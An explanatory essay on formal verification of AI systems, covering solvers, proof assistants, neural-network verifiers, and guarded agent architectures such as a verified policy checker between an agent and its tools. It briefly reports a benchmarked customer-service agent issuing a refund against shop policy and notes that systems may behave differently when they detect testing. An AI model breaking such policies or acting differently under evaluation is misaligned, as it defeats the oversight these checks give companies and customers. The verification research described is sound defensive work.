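# Formal Verification of AI Systems and Declarative Policy Languages

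## What a formal proof about an AI system says

Formal verification means proving mathematically that a computer system meets a stated requirement. Engineers have long used it on circuits, communication protocols and device drivers. "Verified AI" is the goal of building AI systems with strong, ideally provable, assurances that they meet mathematically specified requirements. Much of the recent work concerns agents, which are AI models that act through software and choose their own steps. An agent acts by making tool calls, which are structured requests to run a function with named arguments (say, "refund, order 1182, $40"). In a declarative policy language, a company writes rules with an exact meaning for what an agent may and may not do, and a separate program does the checking.

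Suppose a retailer has a customer-service agent that may issue refunds of up to $500. It needs approval for larger refunds, and it must not send customer records outside the company.

Agents do break rules of this kind. *LedgerAgent* (2026) reproduces the log of one case from τ²-bench, a benchmark of simulated customer-service tasks. A customer who had paid for a tablet by gift card wanted to return it and have the refund sent to a Mastercard. The shop's policy allowed refunds only to the original payment method or to a gift card already on the customer's profile. The agent had retrieved the payment method when it looked up the customer's profile and orders, but it offered the Mastercard refund anyway. An ordered record of a system's actions in a single run, like this log, is called a trace.

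### The form of a guarantee

A formal guarantee has the form "system S, in model M, satisfies specification φ". S is a program running on a computer. M is a mathematical description of S and the relevant parts of its surroundings. The specification φ is the requirement, written in a formal language. The proof shows only that M satisfies φ, written M ⊨ φ. For systems that react to their surroundings, *Trustworthy AI* (2020) treats the environment E as a separate term and writes E, M ⊨ P, where P is the property, to make the assumptions about the outside world explicit.

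Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Safe LLM Agents*, adapt the form to agents. The thing to verify is a plan, a finite sequence of actions, and φ is a formula about the trace that the plan produces. The refund rule then becomes:

*For every call c in the trace: if c issues a refund of more than $500, an approval of c comes earlier in the trace.*

This is a safety property, a requirement that something bad never happens. A finite trace is enough to show a violation. The rule about customer records has the same form, but checking whether an email contains a record requires information-flow tracking, which labels data and copies the labels whenever software copies the data.

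The same program can meet a requirement in one model M and violate it in another. *Satisfiability Modulo Theories*, an introduction to one of the field's main tools, gives the example of a search routine that adds two positions in a list to find the midpoint between them. If M uses the whole numbers of school arithmetic, the sum of two positive numbers is positive, and the routine can be proved to stay inside the list. But a real program may store its numbers in 32 bits, where 2³⁰ + 2³⁰ comes out as −2³¹. The routine then reads outside the list, so the theorem is false in a model with 32-bit numbers. The refund agent could fail because of a mismatch in units. If M counts money in cents and the payment tool takes dollars, there can be a correct proof that no unapproved refund exceeds 50,000, meaning $500, and the company can still lose $50,000 on one call.

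The dependence on φ is harder to remove. A $900 refund paid as two $450 refunds satisfies the formula above. The company may be fine with that, or it may have forgotten to forbid it, and the proof can't settle which. *Reality Is the Final Verifier* (2026) calls these two weak points the model gap and the requirement gap. The model gap can nearly disappear when the relevant world is itself formal, as in checking a mathematical proof. The requirement gap remains whenever the written properties leave out something people wanted.

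*LEANGUARD* (Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence on the size of that second gap. It turned the parts of τ²-bench's retail, airline and telecom policies that a check on tool calls can enforce into 45 formal rules, and placed a checker between the agent and its tools. Across five Qwen language models, agents without the checker executed at least 33 calls that the formal rules forbid, while agents with it executed none. Another language model then judged the same episodes against the original English policy, and flagged between 5.6% and 6.5% of the guarded episodes, compared with 9.7% of the unguarded ones. These percentages are rough because the judge is fallible and can miss evidence that the checker uses, but agents that never violated φ still sometimes violated the policy as people wrote it.

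For "the agent is helpful" to serve as φ, someone has to turn it into a statement that is true or false of each trace. "Every customer who asks for a refund gets one" rewards an agent for paying refunds that customers aren't owed. "Every conversation ends with a rating of four stars or more" depends on the customer's mood, and an agent can also raise ratings by giving away money. Adding clauses would produce other precise properties, but none would be helpfulness, because helpfulness depends on what this customer needed and what a sensible employee would have done, and neither is in the trace. *Containment Verification* (2026) states that its method covers only properties of typed actions, their arguments, modelled events and the state of the system. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) gives examples of requirements that do fit, such as confining an agent to approved systems and enforcing limits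 on the data that can leave.

### The tools

An SMT solver (for "satisfiability modulo theories") is a program that decides whether any values can make a logical formula true, where the formula may involve numbers, strings and similar data. To prove a claim, one asks the solver for a case that violates it. Suppose a cautious programmer has built the refund check so that it allows a refund if the amount *a* is at most $450 or if there is an approval *p*. Does this respect the $500 rule? The question for the solver is whether some *a* and *p* satisfy

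((*a* ≤ 450) or *p*) and (not *p*) and (*a* > 500).

The solver first replaces each comparison with a true-or-false variable and searches for a combination that works. It finds one in which *p* is false and both "*a* ≤ 450" and "*a* > 500" are true. An arithmetic component then rejects this combination, because no number satisfies both comparisons, and adds a constraint to the formula that they can't both be true. No combinations remain, so the solver returns "unsatisfiable", which means that no refund of any amount violates the property. If the programmer had typed 4500 by mistake, the solver would have returned a counterexample, a concrete case that breaks the property, such as *a* = 501 with *p* false.

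Anyone can check a counterexample by plugging in the numbers. An answer of "unsatisfiable", which is the one that counts as a proof, comes with nothing to check. Philipp (2026), in *Zero-Trust Formal Methods*, found wrong "unsatisfiable" answers in z3, a widely used SMT solver, and in three other solvers. To make these answers checkable, the solver can write out a certificate, a list of small deductions, for a much simpler program to check. Philipp had AI agents build such checkers, with proofs that the checkers themselves are correct, and used them to certify all 3,726 solver queries from 20 software packages.

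A model checker takes a description of a system with finitely many states and searches all of them. A toy version of the refund process might have two possible amounts, $600 and $6,000, and let the customer change the request at any time before payment. The search finds a counterexample in which the customer asks for $600, a manager approves, the customer changes the amount to $6,000, and the agent pays. Because the search is exhaustive, it cannot miss this sequence, which a person might well overlook. (The checker that Sankar and colleagues built prevents this particular failure by tying each customer confirmation to one exact proposal and accepting it only once.) *Model Checking*, the lecture Emerson, Clarke and Sifakis gave as winners of the Turing Award for inventing the method, reports that some people use model checkers only for the counterexamples. The method is limited by the number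 of states, which can grow exponentially with the number of processes. A system of *n* processes with *m* states each can have *mⁿ* states, so ten simultaneous refund requests with four stages each have 4¹⁰ combinations, over a million. Compact ways of representing sets of states have made it feasible to check some systems with a regular structure that have more than 10¹²⁰ states, but they do not eliminate the exponential growth.

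A proof assistant, such as Lean, checks each step of a written proof. People or, more recently, AI models write the proofs, and a small program called the kernel accepts or rejects them. *What is the kernel?* explains that this design allows the machinery for finding proofs to be arbitrarily elaborate, because its output is always a proof in a small core language that a separate checker can go through. Proof assistants can handle infinite systems and very general theorems, but a person or an AI model has to come up with the proof. The requirement gap also exists here. Lean's reference manual warns that the software can establish that a statement has a proof, but not that it is the statement anyone intended.

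A method is sound if it never declares a false property proved, and complete if it can prove every true property in its range. People in the field give up completeness fairly readily, since a checker that rejects some correct proofs is only a nuisance, but they treat unsoundness as more serious. Openwall (2026) reports that on July 25, 2026, a repository appeared with a Lean "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, which holds that repeatedly halving even numbers, and tripling odd ones and adding one, always leads to 1. Lean's kernel accepted the proof, and so did Nanoda, an independently written checker. Ramana Kumar had found a bug that let the kernel accept a proof of "false", from which anything follows. Nanoda had an unrelated bug, and Kumar showed that a single proof could exploit both. The release notes of Lean (2026) date the fix to July 28.

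This was a deliberate demonstration, and one participant in the LessWrong discussion *can you hear the shape of a lean soundness bug* points out that anyone who reviewed the proof could find the cheat. That is somewhat reassuring, but it leaves human or AI reviewers doing the kernel's job.

The trusted base is everything that must work correctly for a guarantee to hold but that the proof does not cover. Lean's strictest procedure runs several separately written kernels on the same proof. Even then, the guarantee depends on Lean's logic being sound, the sandbox containing the untrusted proof, and no bug affecting all the kernels at once.

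### Proof and testing

Testing checks a system on some inputs, while a proof covers every input that M allows, including the ones nobody thought of. The blog post *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* illustrates the difference with lean-zip, a compression library that ten AI agents wrote in Lean. The agents proved that compressing and then decompressing any data under a gigabyte returns the original. The blogger had another AI agent test the library with fuzzers, programs that repeatedly run software on mutated inputs. After 105,823,818 runs, it had found no memory errors in the verified code. There are about 4.3 billion different four-byte inputs, some forty times the number of runs. The theorem about compressing and decompressing holds for all of those inputs and for every longer one up to the limit.

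The fuzzers did find two bugs, both outside the proof. A 156-byte file that declared a size of several exabytes crashed the archive parser, for which nobody had written any theorems. The other was a buffer overflow in Lean's runtime. Every compiled Lean program depends on this C++ code, so it is part of the trusted base.

Testing is even more limited for a language model, because its inputs are open-ended text. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) cites a result that finite observations cannot in general certify a property over an unbounded range of inputs. A model that behaves well in ten thousand refund conversations may still misbehave in the next one. However, testing is still needed to compare M with S, which proof cannot do. For example, one has to check the payment tool itself to find out whether it takes dollars or cents.

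### The parts of an agent

A proof about the refund agent could cover its neural network, which is a mathematical function. Network verification proves some theorems about such functions, mostly for networks far smaller than a language model. Most work on agents leaves the network out. *Methods for Formal Verification of Agent Skills* (2026) treats the language model as an adversary that may output anything at all, and proves properties of the code around it. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), by researchers from Google, Nvidia and several universities, argues for the same approach, by analogy with how an operating system treats the programs it runs. This assumption is useful because if the $500 limit holds against every possible output, it also holds when an attacker has planted instructions in a customer's email or the company switches to a new model.

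The code around the network assembles its input, reads the tool calls out of its output and runs them. This code is ordinary software, so the usual verification methods apply, with their usual caveats. The main theorem in *Containment Verification*, for example, is about a state machine that describes the code, not the Python that runs. The theorem also assumes that every effect the agent can have on the outside world passes through the verified boundary. If even one network connection bypasses that boundary, the theorem is still true, but the system is no longer protected.

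The policy is the company's rules written in a formal language such as Cedar. Proofs about it don't require an agent. A solver can check whether any combination of the rules allows a $600 refund without approval, as in the example above.

The policy engine evaluates the policy and allows or denies each call. Sankar and colleagues' engine allows a call only if at least one rule permits it, every applicable requirement holds, no applicable rule forbids it, and no part of the evaluation ends in an error, as it would if the order's status were missing. They prove in Lean that every call the engine allows satisfies the policy's semantics, the exact mathematical meaning of its rules. The agent therefore cannot cause a change that the policy denies, provided that the data reaching the engine match the shop's real records and every consequential call goes through the engine. Both conditions belong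 to the trusted base, along with the operating system and the isolation around the agent.

The last part is the world, such as the bank account, the customer, and the inbox where an email arrives. A proof applies to the world only through M. For example, the engine can stop the agent from emailing a customer record to an outside address. But if the agent sends the record to a colleague who is entitled to see it, and the colleague forwards it to a friend, every theorem about the agent still holds even though the record has leaked.

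## Proofs about the neural network itself

Once training ends, a neural network is a fixed mathematical function, so it can serve as M in the statement M ⊨ φ almost as it stands. The specification usually requires that if the input lies in one region, the output lies in another. In *On the Verification of ML Systems and Models*, Dolcetti, Arceri and colleagues call these two parts preconditions and postconditions. A common example is ACAS Xu, a family of 45 small networks that issue turn advisories to aircraft to prevent collisions. Each network has 300 neurons, takes five numbers describing two aircraft, and scores five possible advisories. One of its properties is that the network does not advise "clear of conflict" if another aircraft is straight ahead and approaching.

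Few tasks come with rules that clear. Nobody can write down which arrays of pixels show a cat, so researchers mostly prove something weaker. Local robustness means that every input within distance ε of a given input x₀ gets the same label as x₀. If the network assigns each label *j* a score *f_j*, and *c* is the label of x₀, the property is:

*For every x in which no coordinate differs from x₀ by more than ε, f_c(x) > f_j(x) for every other label j.*

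For an image with ε = 1/255, each colour value of each pixel may move one step up or down on a scale of 255. Within that distance, the property rules out adversarial examples, which are inputs altered imperceptibly so that the network misclassifies them.

A network can be locally robust around an image and still mislabel it. For example, it may classify a stop sign and every nearby image as a speed limit sign. A local robustness proof also covers only the images near one input, so it doesn't establish robustness around other inputs. Researchers therefore often report certified accuracy, the share of test images that a network classifies correctly and for which a proof shows that no change within ε alters the label.

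### How the tools compute bounds

Most of the networks in this field use the function ReLU(*z*) = max(0, *z*), which leaves positive numbers alone and turns negative ones into zero. Take a tiny network with two inputs, both between 0 and 1:

h₁ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂), h₂ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂), y = h₁ − h₂.

The task is to prove that y ≥ −0.5 for every allowed input.

Interval bound propagation computes a lower and an upper bound on the result of each operation. The sum x₁ + x₂ lies in [0, 2], so h₁ does too. The difference x₁ − x₂ lies in [−1, 1], so h₂ lies in [0, 1]. The lower bound on y is then 0 − 1 = −1, and the upper bound is 2 − 0 = 2. Since [−1, 2] includes numbers below −0.5, the proof fails, although the property is true. The bounds are too loose because interval arithmetic does not track that h₁ and h₂ depend on the same inputs. In fact y cannot be −1, because that would require h₁ = 0, which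 happens only when both inputs are 0, and h₂ = 1, which happens only when x₁ is 1.

Linear relaxation keeps some of that information by bounding each hidden value with linear functions of the inputs. Here h₁ is exactly x₁ + x₂, because the sum is never negative. The other ReLU has a bend inside its range, so the method traps it between straight lines. For *z* between −1 and 1, ReLU(*z*) is at least 0 and at most (*z* + 1)/2. (For a general range [*l*, *u*] containing zero, the upper line is *u*(*z* − *l*)/(*u* − *l*).) Substituting the upper line for h₂ gives

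y ≥ (x₁ + x₂) − (x₁ − x₂ + 1)/2 = (x₁ + 3x₂ − 1)/2 ≥ −0.5.

This proves the property with nothing to spare. It would not prove y ≥ −0.4, which is also true.

Branch and bound removes the remaining slack by splitting the problem into cases. If x₁ ≥ x₂, then h₂ = x₁ − x₂, and y = (x₁ + x₂) − (x₁ − x₂) = 2x₂. If x₁ < x₂, then h₂ = 0 and y = x₁ + x₂. In both cases y lies in [0, 2], so it is never negative and the property holds with a margin. The split helps only because the method still has the linear formulas. With plain intervals, the first case would again give [−1, 2].

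On a real network, the tool computes bounds for each case, discards the cases where the bounds prove the property, and splits the others on another ReLU. It stops when no cases remain or it finds an actual input that violates the property. Interval bounds and linear relaxation alone are sound but incomplete. Adding branch and bound makes the method complete for ReLU networks, at least in exact arithmetic, because after enough splits every ReLU is linear and each case is a linear problem.

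Splitting every ReLU in a network with 300 of them can produce up to 2³⁰⁰ cases, about 10⁹⁰. Guy Katz and colleagues, who introduced the solver Reluplex in 2017, proved that deciding whether some input violates a property of this kind is NP-complete. A violating input is easy to check, but finding one is as hard as solving any logic puzzle over true-or-false variables, because one can rewrite any such puzzle as a network. For example, the clause "a or b or not c" becomes 1 − ReLU(c − a − b), which is 0 when a and b are 0 and c is 1, and 1 for every other combination of zeros and ones. A few more ReLUs force each variable to be 0 or 1. So unless P = NP, no complete verifier is fast on every network.

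This is a worst-case result. The annual competition for these tools, VNN-COMP, includes 100 networks built by this kind of rewriting from puzzles with up to 100 variables. Four tools solved all 100, according to *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026).

### Where the tools stand

Thirteen tools took part in the 2026 competition. The main track had 3,373 instances, each consisting of a network, a property and a time limit. The limits ranged from 20 seconds for small sentence classifiers to about 20 minutes for the largest network. The tools ran on a cloud machine with at most one graphics processor.

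The winner, α,β-CROWN, combines linear relaxation with branch and bound. It tunes the slopes of the relaxation lines by gradient ascent and includes the constraints from each split when it computes the bounds. It solved 3,164 instances, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. Vibecheck came second with 3,108. Two people at Stony Brook University built it in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. PyRAT, from the French research centre CEA-List, came third.

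When Katz and colleagues introduced the ACAS Xu benchmark, verification times ranged from seconds to days, and some runs never finished. In 2026, three tools solved all 186 instances with a limit of 116 seconds each. The property being checked holds in 139 instances and fails in 47.

The networks ranged from about 100 parameters to 138 million. α,β-CROWN proved all 18 properties of the largest, an image classifier called VGGNet16. But some of those properties allow a change to only a single pixel, and a small input region leaves most ReLUs on one side of the bend. The number of parameters is therefore a poor guide to difficulty. Three traffic-sign networks had fewer than two million parameters, with weights or activations that take only the values 1 and −1. α,β-CROWN found counterexamples for 36 of their 45 properties, and no tool proved any of the other nine.

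Developers can train a network to be easier to verify, but this makes it less accurate. The competition report gives figures for classifiers trained this way on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. With ε = 2/255, one network classified 83.5% of test images correctly, and α,β-CROWN could certify 66.0%. With ε = 8/255, a network of the same design classified 57.2% correctly, and the tool could certify 35.5%. Across six such networks, about 5% of the verification tasks timed out, even with 1,000 seconds allowed per image.

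Besides robustness, the benchmarks include properties of working systems. Some test whether a network that predicts power flows keeps each transmission line within its limits, or whether a database network gives a larger estimate for a larger query. Another set checks controllers for a simulated quadrotor against a condition that implies the drone will stabilize.

Tools lost 150 points for each wrong answer and earned 10 for each right one. Eight of the thirteen tools gave at least one answer that the organisers counted as incorrect. Agate, an early prototype, had 955, which its developer attributes to a last-minute bug that corrupted its counterexamples. NeuralSAT had 94, nnenum 58 and α,β-CROWN one. These totals count missing or invalid counterexamples as well as false proofs, which do more harm. SobolBox, by design, gives "unsatisfiable" answers that its developer describes as high-confidence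 but unsound. It estimates the range of a network's outputs by sampling and optimisation, and gives this answer if nothing in that range breaks the property.

Catching a false proof is difficult when nobody knows the right answer. The SoundnessBench test set addresses this by using networks trained to have counterexamples that ordinary attacks struggle to find. It exposed α,β-CROWN's only error and eight of NeuralSAT's. On most benchmarks, an error is discovered only if a rival tool finds a counterexample. On the vision-transformer benchmark, α,β-CROWN proved 123 of 200 properties, while another verifier, ACT, reported proofs of all 200. Its creators had removed images for which attacks easily succeed, and they warn that the benchmark may not expose unsound verifiers. ACT also gave ten incorrect answers on other benchmarks. Its vision-transformer result may well be right, but the competition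 could not establish that. Ladner and colleagues name machine-checkable certificates for "unsatisfiable" answers as a longer-term goal, which would settle such cases.

These proofs also have a model gap, because many verifiers assume exact real-number arithmetic, while a computer runs the network in floating-point arithmetic, which rounds. An input very close to the boundary between two labels can therefore be a counterexample under one kind of arithmetic but not the other. The 2026 rules use one fixed version of one program as the reference for checking counterexamples, which makes the verdicts reproducible, but Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that borderline cases still depend on numerical details.

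### Language models

Of the models in the competition, the vision transformers in that benchmark are the most similar to a language model, and they have two or three layers and about 70,000 parameters. Recent language models have up to hundreds of billions of parameters, according to Dolcetti and colleagues. A transformer is also harder to bound than a plain ReLU network of the same size, because its attention layers multiply activations by one another, and the product of two loose bounds is even looser. Researchers are developing tighter bounds for attention, including Huang, Wei and colleagues (2026) in *Parameterized Abstract Interpretation for Transformer Verification*. Memory is another constraint. Vorobyov and Ilyushin (2026), in *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism*, point out that standard bound-propagation software has to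 hold all its matrices on one processor, and they adapt techniques from large-scale training to spread the matrices over several.

The number of possible inputs also makes verification hard. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) states the goal as a claim about every token sequence in a set *D*. If *D* is all prompts up to length *n*, its size grows exponentially with *n*. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, there are about 10⁹⁰ prompts of 20 tokens, and a verifier that treats the model as a black box must in the worst case try them all. A proof therefore needs a set *D* with structure that the verifier can exploit.

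The task in the competition's safeNLP benchmark is to recognise messages in which a user asks whether they are talking to a robot, or asks a medical question. An existing language model converts generated paraphrases of each sentence into lists of 30 numbers, and the benchmark uses the smallest box containing them all. The property to be proved is that a small network, with one hidden layer of 128 units, gives every point in the box the right class. Of 1,080 such properties, 418 hold and 662 fail. Neither result applies directly to sentences, because a counterexample may be a point that no sentence maps to, and a paraphrase that nobody generated may fall outside the box. The proof also doesn't cover the language model that does the conversion.

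Other researchers verify pieces of an actual language model. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) computes certified bounds on attention in the first two layers of GPT-2, a 124-million-parameter model from 2019, for small regions around a handful of inputs. *Towards Verifiable Transformers* (Somani, 2026) extracts the part of a transformer that handles one narrow task and uses a solver to check claims about that part over a finite set of inputs.

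Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to reverse-engineer a network's internal workings. Much of it relies on sparse autoencoders, auxiliary networks that rewrite a model's activations as a combination of a few features with readable labels. In *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ladner and Althoff (2026) go through GPT-2 layer by layer and bound how much the autoencoder's reconstruction can differ from the real activations when someone replaces words with synonyms. Retraining the autoencoder with verification in mind cut that bound by about 90% in one layer.

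Ladner and Althoff's method does not yet prove a theorem about all of GPT-2. The bounds become useless when a verifier carries a region of inputs through every layer, so they build a new region at each layer from sampled activations. To connect the layers, they would have to show that every output of one block falls inside the region they assumed for the next, but at layer 6 that region was about five times too small. A robustness claim about the whole model might also be false, since GPT-2 changed its predicted next word for 21% of the paraphrases in which they replaced a single word with a synonym.

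Statistical certificates scale much better, because they only require running the model. Suppose the retailer from the refund example samples 10,000 conversations at random from its real traffic and finds no violations. It can then be 95% confident that the true violation rate is below 0.03%, since at any higher rate it would find no violations in a sample that size less than 5% of the time. Two tools in the competition, NNV and n2v, include a more refined version called conformal prediction, which uses a random sample to compute a region that will contain a new output with a chosen probability, such as 99%.

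Unlike a proof, a certificate of this kind allows some violations. A violation rate of 0.03% still permits 300 in a million conversations, and the certificate doesn't identify which ones. It also assumes that future inputs come from the same distribution as the sample. This assumption fails when an attacker searches for a prompt that causes a violation. A proof of robustness holds for every input in its region, including any an attacker chooses.

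### Proofs from an understanding of the network

Bound propagation doesn't use any knowledge of the algorithm a network has learned. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) asked whether such knowledge allows shorter proofs. Their theorems have the form "the average score of the model over this distribution of inputs is at least *b*". Unlike local robustness, this covers the whole distribution, but it permits some errors. Each proof consists of a program that computes *b* from the weights and a mathematical argument that, whatever the weights, the result never exceeds the true average score. The length of the proof is roughly the number of steps the program takes.

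The researchers trained 151 small transformers, each with one layer and one attention head, to output the largest of four whole numbers between 0 and 63. The 64⁴ possible inputs, about 17 million, are few enough to test them all. By inspecting the weights, the researchers found that the models' attention to a number grows exponentially with its size, by a factor of about 3.4 for each step up, and that the models then copy whatever they attend to. They turned this explanation into proofs of different lengths.

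| Proof | Arithmetic operations | Accuracy proved (average) |
|---|---|---|
| Run the model on every input | about 2⁴⁷ | 99.9% |
| Check only inputs with at most three distinct numbers | about 2²⁵ | 95.3% |
| Use the full explanation, without checking triples | about 2²¹ | 70.2% |

The second proof is about four million times shorter than the first. It relies on showing that the model handles a mixed input correctly if it correctly handles all the simpler inputs made from the same numbers. The third proof is 16 times shorter than the second, but the accuracy it guarantees is almost 30 percentage points below the models' real accuracy of 99.9%.

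The loss comes from the parts of the network that the explanation leaves out. These parts look like noise to Gross and colleagues and have almost no effect on the network's actual answers. A proof, however, has to assume that the noise takes its worst possible value on every input, and these worst cases accumulate from one component to the next. In one variant of the short proof for a single-layer model, bounding the noise more crudely cut the proved accuracy from 63% to 0.0003%.

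Better explanations of how a network works help in proving bounds on it. *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (2024) studied networks trained to combine permutations, and its account of how they work gave shorter proofs of tighter bounds than earlier accounts. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) found that one layer of a network trained on clock arithmetic approximately computes an integral. This made it possible to bound the layer in time proportional to its number of parameters, instead of that number multiplied by the number of inputs. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) uses compact proofs to grade explanations, because a more faithful explanation should yield a tighter bound for the same proof length.

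The method needs more work before it can verify large models. According to *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026), the main bottleneck is that people have written the proofs by hand. AI models that write proofs could well remove this bottleneck. I expect them to have more trouble with the noise, because it is in the weights and would remain however quickly the proofs were written.

### What there is to prove

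Gross and colleagues note that their theorem template covers any aspect of performance "for which we have a formal specification". The specification for finding the largest of four numbers takes one line. But even with a verifier fast enough for the largest language models, proving that a model is honest would require a formula for honesty as φ, and there is no agreed formula, over either tokens or activations.

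Specifying honesty over tokens as "the model never outputs a false sentence" would require a formal definition of truth for every English sentence. Even with that definition, a model that repeats a textbook's mistake would violate the specification without being dishonest, and a model that misleads a customer with carefully chosen true sentences would satisfy it.

Honesty depends more on whether speakers' statements match their beliefs, so perhaps the formula should refer to activations and require that the output agree with what the network represents as true. This requires locating that representation, and current methods for reading activations are not stable enough. In an example from Ladner and Althoff, a sentence about culturing a pathogen activates features labelled with that meaning, but after a small change of wording the strongest features concern workplace culture. An auditor relying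 on the features would block the first request and allow the second. Ladner and Althoff also cite findings that two autoencoders trained on the same model and data learn different features. Two teams could therefore write different formulas for "the model represents this as true", and each could prove its own.

"Harmless" has a similar problem. The same answer about the lethal dose of a common painkiller is useful to a nurse and dangerous to someone who is suicidal. Whether an answer leads to harm also depends on events outside the network, so a proof would also need a model of the world. A developer could train a classifier to score harmfulness and prove that every output scores below 0.1. That property is exact, but it guarantees harmlessness only as far as the classifier's scores are accurate, and the classifier is another neural network with its own adversarial examples.

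Particular lies can be ruled out without defining honesty. A chatbot that denies being a machine is dishonest by any definition, and safeNLP uses that case partly because EU law requires chatbots to disclose that they are machines. Other narrow properties are also easy to state over tokens, such as that the model never outputs a password from its instructions, or that its decision on a refund stays the same when the customer's name changes. The second is an instance of what Dolcetti and colleagues call individual fairness, the requirement that similar people get similar outputs. In ACAS Xu, checking ten precise properties exposed 47 violations, even though nobody has a formula for "flies safely".

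This reply seems right to me. Narrow properties are worth proving even if together they never amount to honesty, provided that nobody claims they do. But the reply doesn't settle whether the network is the best place to prove them. To show that a language model never requests an unapproved $600 refund, a verifier would have to cover every prompt that a customer could type. A program between the model and the payment tool only has to compare the refund amount with $500 and look for an approval.

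## Proofs about an AI system's effects on the world

Many of the harms people fear from AI happen beyond the payment tool, in a warehouse, a hospital or a power grid, and a theorem about those harms needs a mathematical description of the place where they happen. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024), a position paper by 17 authors including the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, proposed building AI systems that come with such theorems.

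Dalrymple and colleagues argue that test results carry over only to conditions like those of the test, a limit that also applies to statistical certificates. If human drivers become more aggressive around self-driving cars once they get used to them, for example, a million miles without a test driver intervening would be weak evidence about the next million. A system may also behave differently when it can tell it is being tested. Dalrymple and colleagues cite bridges as a precedent for doing better. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and a deeper theory of civil engineering later brought failures below 0.4% per decade.

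### World model, specification and verifier

Guaranteed safe AI, as Dalrymple and colleagues define it, adds three components to an AI system. The world model describes mathematically how the system affects its surroundings. The safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. The verifier produces a checkable proof or other evidence that the system meets the specification in that world model. In the notation M ⊨ φ, the world model is the part of M that describes the surroundings.

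Suppose the retailer has a robot that fetches returned goods in its warehouse. A neural network steers it, and the specification is that the robot never touches a person while it is moving. The engineers' world model consists of five assumptions:

- The robot never goes faster than 2 metres per second.
- Its brakes take off at least 1 metre per second of speed every second.
- Nobody in the warehouse moves faster than 2 metres per second.
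- The sensor measures the distance to the nearest person to within 0.1 metres.
- A new measurement arrives every 0.1 seconds.

A small program can override the network. Whenever the measured distance is below 6.5 metres, it brakes until the robot stands still.

The proof starts from a moment when the sensor reads 6.5 metres or more, so the true distance is at least 6.4. Before the next reading, the robot covers at most 0.2 metres. If it then has to brake from full speed, it stops within 2 seconds and 2 metres. A person heading straight for it during those 2.1 seconds covers at most 4.2 metres. These distances add up to at most 6.4 metres, so the robot has stopped by the time they meet. The same argument applies after every reading, so it covers a whole day of driving. The proof uses no facts about the neural network, so it holds whatever the network does.

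The engineers deliberately made pessimistic assumptions. If the brakes were in fact twice as strong as assumed, people walked at 1.4 metres per second and the sensor were exact, 2.7 metres would be enough. Their model is a conservative over-approximation, meaning that it includes every behaviour possible in the real warehouse and some that are impossible. If no behaviour in the model violates φ, no real behaviour does either. However, the robot also stops for people who are in no danger, and in a busy warehouse it may hardly move. Dalrymple and colleagues require the world model to cover every future effect that matters to the specification, and to over-approximate these effects where feasible.

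The engineers gave a range for people's walking speed but no probabilities. Economists call this Knightian uncertainty. Other guarantees also need probabilities, so a world model has to handle both. For example, an AI system might decide which patients to isolate during an outbreak on a hospital ward that starts with three cases. Under the system's decisions, the next change in the number of cases is a new infection with some probability *p*, and otherwise a recovery. The hospital knows only that *p* never exceeds 1/3. The outbreak ends at zero cases, and the ward runs out of isolation rooms at ten.

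Give a ward with *x* cases the danger score V(*x*) = 2^(*x* − 10), which is 1 at ten cases. After the next change, the expected score is

*p* · 2V(*x*) + (1 − *p*) · V(*x*)/2 = V(*x*) · (1 + 3*p*)/2.

This is at most V(*x*) whenever *p* ≤ 1/3, even if *p* keeps changing. If a score is never negative and never rises on average, its chance of ever reaching 1 is at most its starting value. With three cases, the starting value is 2⁻⁷, so the probability that the ward runs out of rooms is at most 0.8%. (If *p* is always exactly 1/3, the true probability is 0.7%.) Mathematicians call such a score a supermartingale. Finding one can be very hard, but anyone can check this one with a line of algebra, so it serves as a certificate.

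The robot's guarantee is the strong version of the proposal, a proof that the system always meets its specification in the model. The ward's guarantee is weaker, an upper bound on the probability of violating the specification. Dalrymple and colleagues also allow a third version for cases where nobody can find a proof or formally define the harm. In that version, the verifier estimates an upper bound, and the estimate approaches a correct one with more computing time. This guarantee is much weaker because the estimate may still be too low at any given time.

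They also allow several specifications at once, or a probability distribution over them, because people will disagree about how to define harm. The specification should reflect how much risk society accepts, ideally after collective deliberation, since verification cannot determine whether 0.8% is low enough for the ward.

### What people have built

Robotics has come closest to the warehouse example. Researchers first proved formal guarantees for robots that ran on traditional planning algorithms and control theory, as *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (2026) recounts, and have since extended them to neural networks. *Constrained Decoding for Robotics Foundation Models* (2025) presents a method for large pretrained models that turn sensor data directly into actions. The method restricts the model's output while the robot runs, without retraining, so that the actions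 provably satisfy formulas in signal temporal logic. Signal temporal logic expresses requirements on measured quantities over time, such as "for the next ten seconds, stay at least half a metre from the shelf".

A related technique, shield synthesis, constructs the overriding program from a temporal-logic specification, and the resulting shield enforces that specification for any sequence of proposed actions. Researchers have applied shields to walking in robots controlled by a language model. These techniques all require a model of how the robot moves, which engineers often can't derive for a robot hand that grips and turns objects.

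The proposal's best-funded test has moved away from the physical world. Since mid-2024 the UK government's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has run Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme that David Dalrymple launched. In *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's revised thesis of May 2026, Ammann writes that the original plan was to show that frontier AI could do economically valuable work in safety-critical settings under mathematical guarantees. This was meant to build agreement that powerful AI should be deployed only through a "gatekeeper", a verified framework between the AI and the world. The University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* reported in April 2025 that nine teams would work on applications. One application team interviewed more than 80 people who work in pharmaceutical supply chains and built mathematical models of their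 work.

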